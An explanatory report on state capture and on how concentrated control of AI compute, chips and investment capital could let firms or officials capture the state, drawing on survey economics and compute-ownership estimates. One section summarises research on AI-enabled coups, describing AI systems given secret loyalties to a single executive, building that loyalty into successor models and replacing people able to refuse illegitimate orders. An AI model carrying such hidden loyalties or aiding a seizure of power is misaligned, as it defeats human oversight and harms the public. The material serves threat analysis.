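# Control of AI Compute and Capital, and Checks on State Capture

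## What state capture means and why AI resources matter to it

State capture occurs when private interests shape laws, rules and official decisions to their own advantage. The term got its modern meaning in 2000, when *Seize the state, seize the day*, by the economists Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, applied it to parts of the former Soviet bloc where some firms had paid to shape the new laws. AI resources matter to state capture because the most capable AI systems need specialised chips and very large sums of money. Few companies have both, and few governments can regulate those companies. An official who wants to direct AI, or a company that wants to direct officials, therefore has to deal with only a handful of people.

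"Checks on state capture" can mean safeguards against companies taking over parts of the state, or against the state taking over companies. AI gives reason to want both, but they conflict, because whatever makes a government strong enough to resist a rich company also gives officials more ways to threaten it.

### Compute, capital and revenue

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. A hospital whose doctors dictate their notes into a rented transcription service depends on somebody else's compute. If the owner of the data centre cuts the service off or puts another customer first, the doctors have to type their notes again.

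Capital is the money that investors and lenders put up before a project earns anything. They have power over the project when they can release that money in stages. For example, a bank that lends a family money to build a house can withhold the next payment until the roof meets its conditions.

Revenue is the money customers pay, together with the taxes a government collects on it. If one factory pays most of a town's taxes, the council will think hard before fining it for polluting the river, even if the owner never contacts the council.

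Different organisations often hold these sources of power. A developer can have plenty of revenue but rent every chip it uses, and a pension fund can supply capital without knowing how to run a data centre. But revenue attracts capital, capital buys compute, and compute earns revenue, so control over one tends to lead to control over the others.

### What the firm survey found

Hellman and colleagues distinguished state capture from influence and administrative corruption. In their terms, a firm captures the state when it shapes the rules through private payments to officials, and exercises influence when it shapes them without paying. Administrative corruption is bribery over how officials apply existing rules. A haulier who pays an inspector to ignore an overweight lorry commits administrative corruption, while one who pays legislators to rewrite the weight limits captures the state. Hellman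 and Kaufmann told a South African commission of inquiry in 2018, in *State Capture in Transition*, that the distinction does not depend on the size of the bribe or the rank of the official.

Their evidence came from a 1999 survey by the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which covered nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries. The surveyors drew firms at random from business directories, subject to minimum quotas. They asked managers whether private payments to officials had directly and significantly affected their business, asking in turn about parliament, the executive, the criminal and civil courts, the central bank and the political parties. Each country's level of capture was the share of its firms that said they were affected. Other answers identified the "captor firms", which had themselves provided such benefits to officials.

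In high-capture countries, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms. But the enterprise sector as a whole grew at somewhat less than half the rate of firms in low-capture countries, where captors gained little. Captor firms in high-capture countries were also more than five times as likely as other firms to have seen their property become more secure, while the average firm's property was less secure there than in low-capture countries. Captors were buying security that the state should have provided to everyone. They were often newcomers, and Hellman and colleagues concluded that they paid for influence to compete with large incumbents, which had formal ties to the state and had inherited their influence.

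Managers answering such a survey may hide their own bribes or exaggerate their rivals', and a fast-growing firm has more money for bribes, so the growth figures alone cannot establish whether the bribes or the growth came first. Some support comes from a study that did not rely on managers' answers. Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev counted the preferential treatments that named firms received in Russian regional laws from 1992 to 2000, as Kaufmann recounts in *State Capture Matters* (2024). They found that politically powerful firms performed better, and that capture hurt firms without political power and reduced small-business growth and the regions' capacity to tax.

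State capture also occurs in rich countries, and it can be legal. Drawing on a 2004 World Economic Forum survey of firms in 104 countries, Hellman and Kaufmann report low levels of capture in Scandinavia and much higher levels in the United States, Brazil and many other countries. Rich countries often had little everyday bribery but a good deal of capture, some of it close to legal. People who can shape the law can make their own methods lawful, for instance through campaign finance rules, so legality is a poor test of whether capture has taken place.

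### Three relations between firms and officials

The term "state capture" originally described capture by private firms. Scholars have since added presidents, ministers and parties as possible captors, and International IDEA's *State Capture* (2025) allows for captors inside government, outside it, or both at once. The wider usage suits cases like South Africa's, where the inquiry concerned both a business family, the Guptas, and a president, Jacob Zuma, and studying only one side would be artificial. But it also covers very different situations, and the remedy for one can be useless or harmful in another.

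Merrowby, a hypothetical company, trains AI models, runs them in its own two data centres and sells them to hospitals, banks and one ministry.

Suppose Merrowby, an AI company, wants fewer competitors. It promises the minister a well-paid seat on its board after the next election. The minister's staff then add a licensing test to the AI safety bill. Merrowby's lawyers drafted the test, and only Merrowby can pass it. This is state capture as Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann define it, because the firm gives an official a private benefit in return for influence over the law.

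Now suppose the minister wants something from Merrowby. The company's assistant summarises the news for millions of people, and some summaries mention a scandal at the ministry. An aide calls the company to say that the grid connection for its third data centre may be delayed, and adds that the summaries have been unhelpful. Merrowby changes them. This is political control of firms, in which officials use public powers to direct companies for their own ends.

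In a final version, the minister and Merrowby benefit each other without anyone applying pressure. The minister's family buys shares in Merrowby, the ministry gives the company an exclusive contract without a tender, and Merrowby supplies the minister's election campaign with voter analysis at a price no other candidate can get. Merrowby has become a favoured firm, one that gets contracts, licences, capital or protection because of its standing with officials rather than under a general rule. A rival with a cheaper product, the taxpayer and the opposition all lose.

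Shared interest of this kind can reinforce itself. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) calls this a "Medici vicious circle", in which money buys political power and political power makes money. On this theory, firms with more market power have more ability and more need to seek political power. Tunisia under President Ben Ali is a documented case. After the revolution, the state confiscated 220 firms from his family. Researchers whose work Kaufmann reviews matched these firms with tax records, and their results indicated that the rules on who could enter an industry had served the family's businesses. In the United States, OSW's *Tech oligarchs in the US* (2026) describes "mutual dependence" between the Trump administration and Silicon Valley. It traces technology executives' political influence to the products and platforms they control as well as to their campaign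 money. *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) describes a loop in which the federal government depends more and more on large technology firms for infrastructure and computing capacity. Dependence alone would not show that either side is abusing it.

An exclusive contract could appear in any of the three Merrowby stories, so it does little to distinguish them. It helps more to ask who could have refused. An independent business actor is a company, investor or owner that could refuse officials and survive, because its income, assets and legal position do not depend on their favour. Testing Merrowby's independence would mean asking how much of its income comes from the ministry, how soon other customers could replace that income, whether officials can hold up its supply of chips or electricity, and whether a court would hear its complaint before it ran out of money. Most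 real companies would be independent in only some of these respects.

Even a large company can depend on its political connections, and share prices sometimes show how much. The economist Raymond Fisman, in work that Kaufmann also describes, looked at days when rumours spread that Indonesia's President Suharto was ill. Firms with close ties to Suharto lost value compared with less connected ones, which suggests that much of their worth came from those ties.

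A company that passes the test can resist the government but may choose not to. Merrowby, for example, might see no profit in refusing the minister. Historically, businesses with this freedom have a mixed record of restraining governments. A company that officials cannot coerce may also be well placed to capture the state itself.

### Where ordinary politics ends

Governments regulate companies and subsidise industries they think important, and companies lobby governments. Most of this is ordinary politics. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) sorts dealings between states and AI firms into four kinds, according to whether the state or the firm acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other. States weaken firms through antitrust suits and compulsory audits, for example, and strengthen them through subsidies and priority access to chips. The scheme usefully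 shows that states and AI companies are not always rivals. But because it sorts actions by who gains power, it puts an audit that the law requires of every developer in the same class as one that a minister orders for a single critic.

Those two audits differ in how much discretion the official has, meaning freedom to decide a case without a binding general rule or effective review. Regulation is ordinary when the same rule covers every firm in the same position, the official's reasons relate to the rule's purpose, and a court can check them. Industrial policy is ordinary when any firm that meets published conditions can have the subsidy. This standard is harder to apply to AI because only three or four firms in a market may be able to build what the government wants, and a rule written in general terms can have only one possible beneficiary.

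Because capture can be legal, it is harder to tell when lobbying counts as capture. Kaufmann and Hellman measured part of the difference. In a 2002 round of the firm survey, managers rated how much influence various groups had had on recent laws affecting their business. The researchers compared the rating for people with close personal ties to political leaders with the rating for the manager's own trade association, and called the gap "crony bias". When the gap is small, lobbying is still something like an open contest of arguments, but as it grows, most firms' lobbying has less effect on the decision. Because the measure records managers' perceptions, a large gap is more a warning sign than proof of capture.

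### From a few owners to a lasting loss

Concentrated control of AI resources can threaten self-government in four steps. First, a few companies, lenders or agencies hold a resource that everyone else needs. Second, because there are few holders, officials can gain leverage over them one by one, the holders can gain leverage over officials, or the two can make a deal. Third, opposition weakens because the newspapers, rival firms, campaigners and parties that might object need the same compute, money or contracts. Fourth, the arrangement becomes hard to undo because those who benefit from it also control the means of changing it. The process can stop at any step. There may be more owners than there appear to be, courts may protect them, and an opposition may find other resources.

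The last link has a precedent in the post-communist countries. Hellman argued that some of them became stuck in a "partial reform equilibrium", in which the early winners from half-finished reforms used their gains to block further reform. Others escaped. Hellman and Kaufmann found less capture where civil liberties were stronger, at any given pace of economic reform, and more progress towards a market economy where governments changed hands more often. Kaufmann says these associations do not prove cause. They suggest that capture of the familiar kind is reversible while voters, journalists and rival firms keep some power of their own.

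People concerned with catastrophic risk fear that advanced AI could take that power away. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, set out the case in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile first published in 2025 by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Hadshar defines the outcome as one in which "a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future". This goes far beyond state capture, since a captured regulator, or even a captured government, would leave many important decisions to other people.

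Anyone who wants to run a large company or seize a government today needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argued that AI able to do most human work would remove this limit, and would also make it much easier to turn money into work, because an owner with more compute could run more copies. Workers would lose the leverage of withholding their labour. Governments that drew most of their revenue from AI companies would have less reason to look after citizens who no longer funded the state. Elections might continue, with candidates competing over handouts while a small group decided foreign policy and investment.

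Several things that have ended bad regimes would then stop working. Strikes would have no force if machines did the work, and uprisings would have little if machines also did the fighting. AI systems could keep carrying out a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. If one power dominated the world, no foreign rival would be left to bring it down. This is why Hadshar and others treat concentrated control of AI as a possible permanent loss of self-government, and rank it with other catastrophes.

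The survey evidence shows that a few firms can profit while the wider economy suffers, and the history of partial reform shows winners defending their position. Neither shows that their position would be permanent, a claim that depends on a forecast about automation. Hadshar said in the same interview that if AI stopped improving, the worry would be moderate concentration, within the historical range. The 80,000 Hours profile also gives reasons why power might stay spread out: AI might turn out less powerful than expected, competitors might keep pace with the leader, and most people who are powerful today would lose from extreme concentration and so have reason to resist it. One argument for some concentration is that a developer without rivals would feel less pressure to neglect safety.

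Hadshar also raises the concern that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so. This difficulty applies to every proposed check.

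## Who owns AI compute and what control of it allows

An AI model reaches its users through a chain of companies. One company designs the chip, others manufacture it, another installs it in a data centre, and a developer rents time on it to train the model and answer users. Each can in principle refuse to supply the next, but few can do so cheaply, because a supplier that turns away its largest customer loses that customer's revenue.

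### From chip design to data centre

If Merrowby wants to fill its third data centre, it will probably approach Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of AI production and found that a single firm supplied about 86% of accelerators. Nvidia would lose little revenue by refusing Merrowby. It could not refuse its largest buyers so easily, because its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, so a refusal would hurt them less than it would hurt Merrowby.

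Nvidia in turn depends on a few other companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working accelerator. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC has no other supplier for these machines, and ASML could not easily replace TSMC as a customer, so both have a strong reason to keep trading. A government with authority over one of them may care less about the lost sales, so states can use export licences at these stages as leverage.

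Akimitsu compares the stages on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. ASML's machines score 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud services, which rent out computers over the internet, score 1,410, and the use of AI models scores about 1,150. So concentration is highest in the early stages.

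A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain that one or a few suppliers control. The danger is losing the supply, and the price can matter little. For example, China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by only 0.1%, but a manufacturer without gallium could not make the chip at all.

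A company can also depend on suppliers it has never dealt with. A hospital's transcription service, for example, may depend on a developer, a cloud company and several chip makers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map the links between about 9,700 organisations. The map is good evidence of who relies on whom. It is weaker evidence of who could end the relationship, because suppliers' rights to end a service are usually set out in private contracts that public documents omit.

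### Owners and users

The largest data-centre owners are known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

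To produce these figures, Epoch AI first estimates how many AI chips the main vendors have delivered, using earnings reports and analysts' estimates. It then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures and press reports. Because chips differ in speed, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The figures use an informal definition of ownership, so outside investors may own part of a data centre assigned to a technology company.

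An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%. Both estimates show a rise, so the direction is more certain than the level. The ownership series stops at the end of 2025, and the stock of chips has grown quickly since. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's total capacity nine months earlier.

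OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a newer company that specialises in renting out AI chips, while Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Some of the companies they rent from are also competitors. Google develops its own models, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by xAI, a rival developer that is now part of SpaceX.

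Hyperscalers use much of their compute for work unrelated to the most capable models. Meta, for instance, uses a large share of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's running total at the end of 2025.

### How concentrated is the use of compute?

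Compute is unevenly divided among those five frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The amounts below are rough estimates for December 2025 from the same Epoch AI index, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 25.8% | 668 |
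| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6.127 | | 100% | 2,219 |

A market with a score of about 2,200 is highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800. It would not have been under the 2010 guidelines, which set the threshold at 2,500.

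The comparison is limited as evidence of concentration because any list of five firms will cross the current threshold. Even five firms of equal size score 2,000. Counting every user changes the result. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Measured against that total, the five developers contribute only about 325 to 580 points, and the score would approach 1,800 only if the remaining users included several very large ones. The guidelines are also meant for markets in which firms compete for customers, and a developer's use of its own or rented chips is not such a market.

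Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it used, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gave almost the same result. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. For DeepMind, Epoch AI had to guess what fraction of Google's chips the laboratory uses, and thought anything from a third to two-thirds plausible. If DeepMind were at the top of its range and the others at their medians, the five-firm score would rise to about 2,450.

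For questions of power, the sum's most serious omission is who owns the chips. It counts Anthropic and Google DeepMind as separate users, although Google owns some of the chips that Anthropic runs on. A similar sum for owners would be at least about 1,150 points, with 625 (25 squared) from Google's quarter of world compute and at least 530 from the other four hyperscalers. Neither total shows that the two largest independent developers rely on a few chip owners for their compute.

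### Why scale favours the leaders

According to Akimitsu's summary, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2025 that economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent push the market for large AI models towards concentration. The simplest of these economies comes from fixed costs. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion training a model. A developer with a million customers needs $1,000 from each to recover the cost, while one with 10,000 customers needs $100,000 from each. Economies of scope work similarly, since the same model can serve both hospitals and banks.

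Large developers also reserve supply in advance. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. Newcomers have to bid for what is left. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Revenue then pays for the next cluster of chips. Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world total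 triples. Their share reaches about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Growth on that scale would soon run into the limits of chip production and finance. The hyperscalers are already close to the financial limit. Their capital spending reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and for four of the five it now exceeds the cash their businesses generate, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

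Several things limit the leaders' advantage. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about a factor of three a year. As a result, poorer groups can often match a leading model a year or two later. Lately they have caught up faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by only four months since January 2026, though the gap has widened slightly. Developers can also rent compute from new providers such as CoreWeave and SpaceX.

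Customers move between models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, no provider had more than 19% of use in July 2026, and Chinese developers together had about 66%. Akimitsu cautions that these figures cover one platform at one moment, and a platform made for switching probably attracts customers who like to switch.

Cheaper and more open models mainly narrow the gap in what a single copy can do. Anyone who downloads a free model still needs chips to run it, and a company with a hundred times as many chips can run about a hundred times as many copies. So even if everyone had equally good models, the owners of compute would keep much of their advantage.

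### Choosing customers and cutting them off

Compute providers have the most freedom to choose their customers when compute is scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the hyperscalers expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year and still not have enough compute to meet demand. In a shortage, providers decide who has to wait, usually on commercial grounds such as contract length or price. But a provider that wanted to please a minister by turning away a critical newspaper could claim that capacity had run out, and the newspaper would have trouble proving otherwise.

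Cutting off an existing customer is more drastic, and the harm depends on how quickly the customer can switch providers. Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a single Amazon campus in Indiana housed the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s for Anthropic. Replacing that much capacity during a shortage would be slow and expensive. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would also lose by far its largest outside customer for Trainium. CoreWeave is in a weaker position than Amazon, because two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, brought in 65% of its revenue in early 2026, and it could hardly afford to refuse either.

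Small customers have no such leverage over their cloud providers. A provider could drop a newspaper, a campaign group or a small political party without any visible effect on its accounts. The power to cut off service probably matters most for politics in these cases, since the organisations that criticise governments and large companies are seldom large customers. The ownership figures show only that owners could use their position this way, and are not evidence that any owner has.

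Data centre owners can also have some control over other companies' models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud service. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI does not control that compute, so it could not, for example, use those chips for its own research.

### Exclusive access and AI labour

Developers can also keep their best models for themselves. In their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the possible consequences. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Anthropic, for example, developed one version of Claude between January and March 2024 and released it in June. At the usual pace of progress, this head start is a modest advantage, but Davidson estimates a 40% chance that once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in four months.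 At that pace, a developer that delayed release by four months would have models ahead of the public's by roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

Access could also narrow inside the company. Many employees can now use versions of a model with few safety restrictions. If models became able to design weapons or break into military networks, a company would have good reasons to limit who could use them, though its chief executive might be exempt. Sharing the model more widely would not fully solve this if only a few people had enough compute to get the best results from it.

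The report's central argument, which Hadshar has also made elsewhere, is that AI could replace people who are able to refuse orders. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups. In 1973, two senior US Justice Department officials left their posts rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. AI systems in such posts could be trained to obey one leader openly, or they could have secret loyalties. A chief executive could tell the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of models loyal to the executive. Those models would then build the same loyalty into their successors, and some of the loyal models could eventually run military equipment.

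This argument depends on more than control of chips. A cloud company can switch off a tenant's AI workers but cannot give them orders, because the tenant controls the model. To do that, the company would need its own obedient model, perhaps a retrained open-weight one. Forethought also accepts that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and expects pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. It fears that this pressure will fail in an emergency, or when a popular leader insists.

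The report also predicts that there will be fewer leading projects, because costs are rising and governments may merge projects for security. The evidence is mixed, and some of it is in the report's own footnotes. Only four groups trained models near the cost frontier between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have since. At the end of 2025, the largest developer had 28% of the top five developers' combined compute, so none was close to a monopoly.

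### How many AI workers could one company run?

Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading project could command the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The calculation has three steps:

1. The project has enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second. The report's other figures imply this total.
2. A human-level AI needs as much computing power as a human brain, which estimates place between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ calculations per second. Dividing the total by these gives between 1 million and 10 billion copies, each thinking at human speed.
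3. An AI can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American worker does about 1,800. Each copy therefore does the work of nearly five people.

The compute in the first step looks attainable. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit calculations per second at its peak, so 10²³ is about 50 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025. It would need 29 times as much by the end of 2030, which means slightly less than doubling every year. Its compute has recently quadrupled each year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. OpenAI could still reach 50 million if growth slowed a great deal.

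The second step is much less certain. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000, which accounts for the whole width of the final range. The same method gives between about 34,000 and 345 million copies for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. No one knows whether an AI able to do an expert's job would need only as much computing power as the expert's brain. If it needed a hundred times more, the 2030 range would fall to between 50,000 and 500 million workers.

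Peak calculations per second are also a poor guide to how many AI agents a chip can run, because memory and the connections between chips matter too. An index that accounts for these shows that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. But in a test with the Kimi K3 model, Nvidia's GB300 chip handled about half the work the index predicted, according to the Russian trade report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Errors of this size are small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

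The calculation also assumes that the project uses all its chips to run workers. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers. A company that stopped serving customers would lose the revenue that pays for its chips, so it could not do this for long without another source of money.

Forethought says that such a workforce would put orders of magnitude more labour into military research, cyberattack and strategic planning than the whole world does now. About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. The low end of the estimate is a quarter of that number, so it supports the claim only for fields with few workers. The high end is 2,500 times as large.

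A seizure of power might need far fewer workers than any of these totals, because the officials, engineers and officers whose refusal could stop it are not that numerous. Whether AI can do their jobs and will obey matters more than the number of workers. According to the report, published in April 2025, all the dangers it described required much more advanced AI than existed then. Understanding AI observes that AI has since had a large effect in mathematics, physics and cybersecurity. Soldiers are harder to replace because their work requires machines that can act in the physical world. One rough estimate in the report is that a humanoid robot would cost $18 an hour to run, falling below $1 with mass production, but robots able to match people at every physical task would still require significant technical progress.

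## How investors and lenders gain a hold over AI companies

AI developers commit to chips and data centres years before customers pay for them, and outside investors and lenders provide much of the money needed in the meantime. In return, they may ask for votes, a board seat or a veto. Even a funder with none of these can refuse to provide more money, which can matter more than a vote to a company that loses money every month.

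### What each kind of money buys

An ordinary share carries a vote on who sits on the board. If Merrowby sold 30% of its shares to one fund, the fund could bargain for a board seat or a veto over any sale of the company, although the other shareholders together could still outvote it. Renta (2025) argues in *Who Will Control AI?* that a 2024 change to the law of Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, lets large early investors effectively control boards.

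A company can also sell shares without votes. Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic, a stake worth at least $260 billion when the company went public in November 2026. All of these shares are non-voting, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Investors without votes can still make part of their funding conditional. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, but $30 billion of that depended on milestones (Nolan, 2026).

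A lender gets no vote, so its hold over a company comes from the loan contract. The contract might require Merrowby to keep a minimum amount of cash, or forbid it to pledge its chips to anyone else. If Merrowby broke a condition, the bank could demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, so a lender may have little influence until the company struggles, and then a great deal. Lending can also win a bank other business. Goldman Sachs led a $20 billion loan to SpaceX, xAI's parent, in March 2026. Two months later SpaceX put Goldman first among the banks selling its shares, although Morgan Stanley had long been closer to its founder, Elon Musk. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* suggests the loan as one possible explanation.

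Suppliers also fund AI companies. Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses to train its models, put $30 billion into OpenAI in 2026. Under long cloud contracts, developers commit to paying their suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", a phrase from its listing documents quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These contracts burden a company much as debt does, because it must pay even if its customers leave.

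### How founders keep control

Founders who sell most of a company can still control it if their own shares carry extra votes. At SpaceX, insiders' shares have ten votes each and the shares sold to the public have one, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. At that ratio, insiders need slightly more than 9% of the shares for a majority of the votes. Musk's shares gave him 85% of the vote when SpaceX filed to list in May 2026. Mark Zuckerberg has more than 60% of the vote at Meta, according to Renta.

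Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, but they also jointly hold a special share that always carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share casts about 1,004 votes when all other shares cast 1,000, and about 2,008 when they cast 2,000. Issuing more ordinary shares therefore doesn't dilute its voting power, as it would with ten-vote shares. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the special share. The arrangement winds down once fewer than three eligible founders remain.

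The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust's independence is disputed. Before Anthropic published its listing documents, Whitehead argued in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that a large enough majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust, which left ultimate authority with the founders, Amazon and Google. Mowshowitz concluded from those documents that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. If so, Amazon and Google have less power than Whitehead feared.

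Founder control makes it harder for officials to influence a company through its investors. But it also means officials have fewer people to persuade or threaten (four at Anthropic and one at SpaceX).

### OpenAI's need for outside money

OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jin in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, Interfax-Ukraine reported. Revenue grew by about half from the previous quarter, so the loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%, even though it rose in dollars from $10.1 billion. Four quarters like the third would cost investors about $44 billion.

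Investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in a funding round completed on March 31, valuing the company at $852 billion including the new money (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised $30 billion each, which together made up 90% of the total. Microsoft, venture capital firms and asset managers also took part, and individuals put in over $3 billion through their banks. If OpenAI kept losing money at the third quarter's rate, $122 billion would last a little under three years. This estimate is rough because a company can pay for equipment long before the full cost appears in its operating results.

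OpenAI had more difficulty raising its next round. It first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion after reassessing investor demand, according to Nairametrics. By November 6 it had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with Coatue and T. Rowe Price among the investors. CNBC later put the round at $15 billion, which would cover about four months of losses at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI had also postponed its stock-market listing to 2027, so it would need private investors for longer.

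The November investors limited what OpenAI could spend by offering less money than it wanted. But they still valued the company at 47% more than in March, so they were not dictating terms.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation formally controls the company and can appoint and remove its directors. It owns 26% of the company, although Microsoft's stake was slightly larger, at 27%, in late 2025. Whitehead doubts how much the foundation's power matters, because many of the same people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company, and sees control moving towards the chief executive, Sam Altman.

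OpenAI's investors have nonetheless helped to reverse a decision of its board. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, which it had the right to do. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, campaigned for his return. Five days later Altman was back and two of the directors who had dismissed him had resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. Because staff also campaigned, it is hard to say what the investors could have achieved alone. More recently, some shareholders have privately suggested replacing Altman, who owns no direct stake in OpenAI, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*.

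Public officials have also affected what investors could get. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control. It still lifted some caps on investors' profits, and Altman said the new structure would make raising capital easier, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI nonprofit keeps control as Sam Altman backs off restructuring plan*. Investors could therefore earn more, but they did not gain control of the board.

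### Following Amazon's money

In circular financing, a supplier invests in its own customer, and the customer spends heavily on what the supplier sells. Amazon's deal with OpenAI works like this:

1. Amazon paid OpenAI $15 billion for shares in the first quarter of 2026.
2. It paid another $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after the end of June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*.
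3. OpenAI pays Amazon for cloud computing. It already had a $38 billion contract, and when Amazon invested, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years. This includes about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips.
4. Amazon pays builders and chip manufacturers for new data centres. It planned about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, for all its customers and its own needs.
5. Businesses pay to use OpenAI's models. Some buy through Amazon, the only outside cloud company that may distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents.

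If the extra $100 billion is spread evenly, it comes to $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's investment would cover the first four years. Outsiders cannot trace the money, because OpenAI can pool Amazon's investment with its other funds and the cloud contract is not public.

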